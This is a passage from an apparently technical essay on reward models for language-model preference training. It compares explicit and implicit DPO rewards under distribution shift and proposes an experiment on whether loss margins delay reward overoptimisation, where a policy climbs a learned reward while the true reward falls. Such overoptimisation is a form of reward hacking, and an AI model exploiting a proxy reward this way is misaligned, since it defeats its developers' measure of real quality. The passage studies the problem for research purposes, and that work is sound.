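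On data from the training distribution, the explicit and implicit reward models performed about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. A developer who looked only at held-out accuracy on that data would therefore see no reason to prefer either. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of comparisons. Across the shifted settings, the implicit model's accuracy fell by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

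Lin and colleagues also tested two kinds of shift separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the answers, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had a Llama 3 model write new answers, before and after preference training, and GPT-4 labelled the new pairs. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both cases. The second test resembles what happens during policy training, although the policy that wrote the answers was not optimised against these reward models.

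The difference also affected the policies. Lin and colleagues first trained a small model with DPO, which won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. They then ran two more rounds in which a reward model labelled the policy's new answers. The win rate rose to 13.9% with an explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first round.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) offers the explanation that implicit rewards depend more than explicit ones on superficial cues in individual tokens. An implicit reward adds up how much more likely training has made each token of an answer, and two answers with the same meaning may share few tokens. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation, which can be similar for both answers. The paper finds that implicit rewards often do worse on familiar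 data too, whereas Lin and colleagues found that the two kinds tied there. Either way, the effect of a margin in DPO may not carry over to a separate reward model.

### The missing experiment

None of the studies discussed here changes only a reward model's margin term and then measures true reward as a policy trains against that model. Llama 2's comparison of margins measured only accuracy. Chittepu and colleagues compared DPO with and without a fixed margin but didn't track true reward as the policies moved away from the reference.

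In the closest test, reported in APLOT, Li and colleagues trained reward models with different losses on 40,000 Skywork pairs and used them for best-of-N on 300 unfamiliar prompts, with N up to 405. A larger reward model provided the gold score, which kept rising with APLOT but levelled off or fell with several of the other losses once the KL divergence passed 2, or N of about 19. This is encouraging, but they report no repeated runs, and the gold model comes from the same project as the training data, so it may share errors with the models it scored. Best-of-N also can't move a policy as far as training can.

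APLOT was also tested with PPO. The policy trained with its reward model averaged 58.6 on nine benchmarks, compared with 56.9 for one trained with a Skywork reward model and 55.7 before training. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and coding, and the paper gives only the final scores, so the results can't show whether the margin delayed overoptimisation.

A direct test could extend Gao and colleagues' design. A gold model would label pairs of responses sampled from the reference policy, with Bradley–Terry noise so that some preferences remain uncertain. Researchers would train reward models from the same starting weights, on the same pairs in the same order, with constant margins of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. They would need to tune the learning rate and training length separately for each margin, because a margin makes the loss steeper.

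The comparison would also have to separate better rankings from wider score gaps. Before policy training, researchers could rescale each reward model's scores so that the gaps between the reference policy's answers average the same size. They could then train policies at several strengths of the KL penalty and run best-of-N as a check, since rescaling the scores doesn't change which answer it picks.

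Researchers would record the learned reward, the gold reward and the KL divergence at regular intervals during training. They would also use the gold model to label new pairs of answers from the current policy, to show how the reward model's accuracy changes as the policy's answers change. If a margin improves accuracy only on the original test pairs, the gold reward should peak at about the same height and KL divergence as it does without the margin. A higher peak, repeated across runs, would be evidence that the margin helps where the guarantees no longer apply.

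One run per margin wouldn't be enough. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between runs requires about 16 runs per margin, which is practical only with small models. People would also need to label some of the answers from around the peak, because a gold model may make the same mistakes as the reward models trained on its labels.
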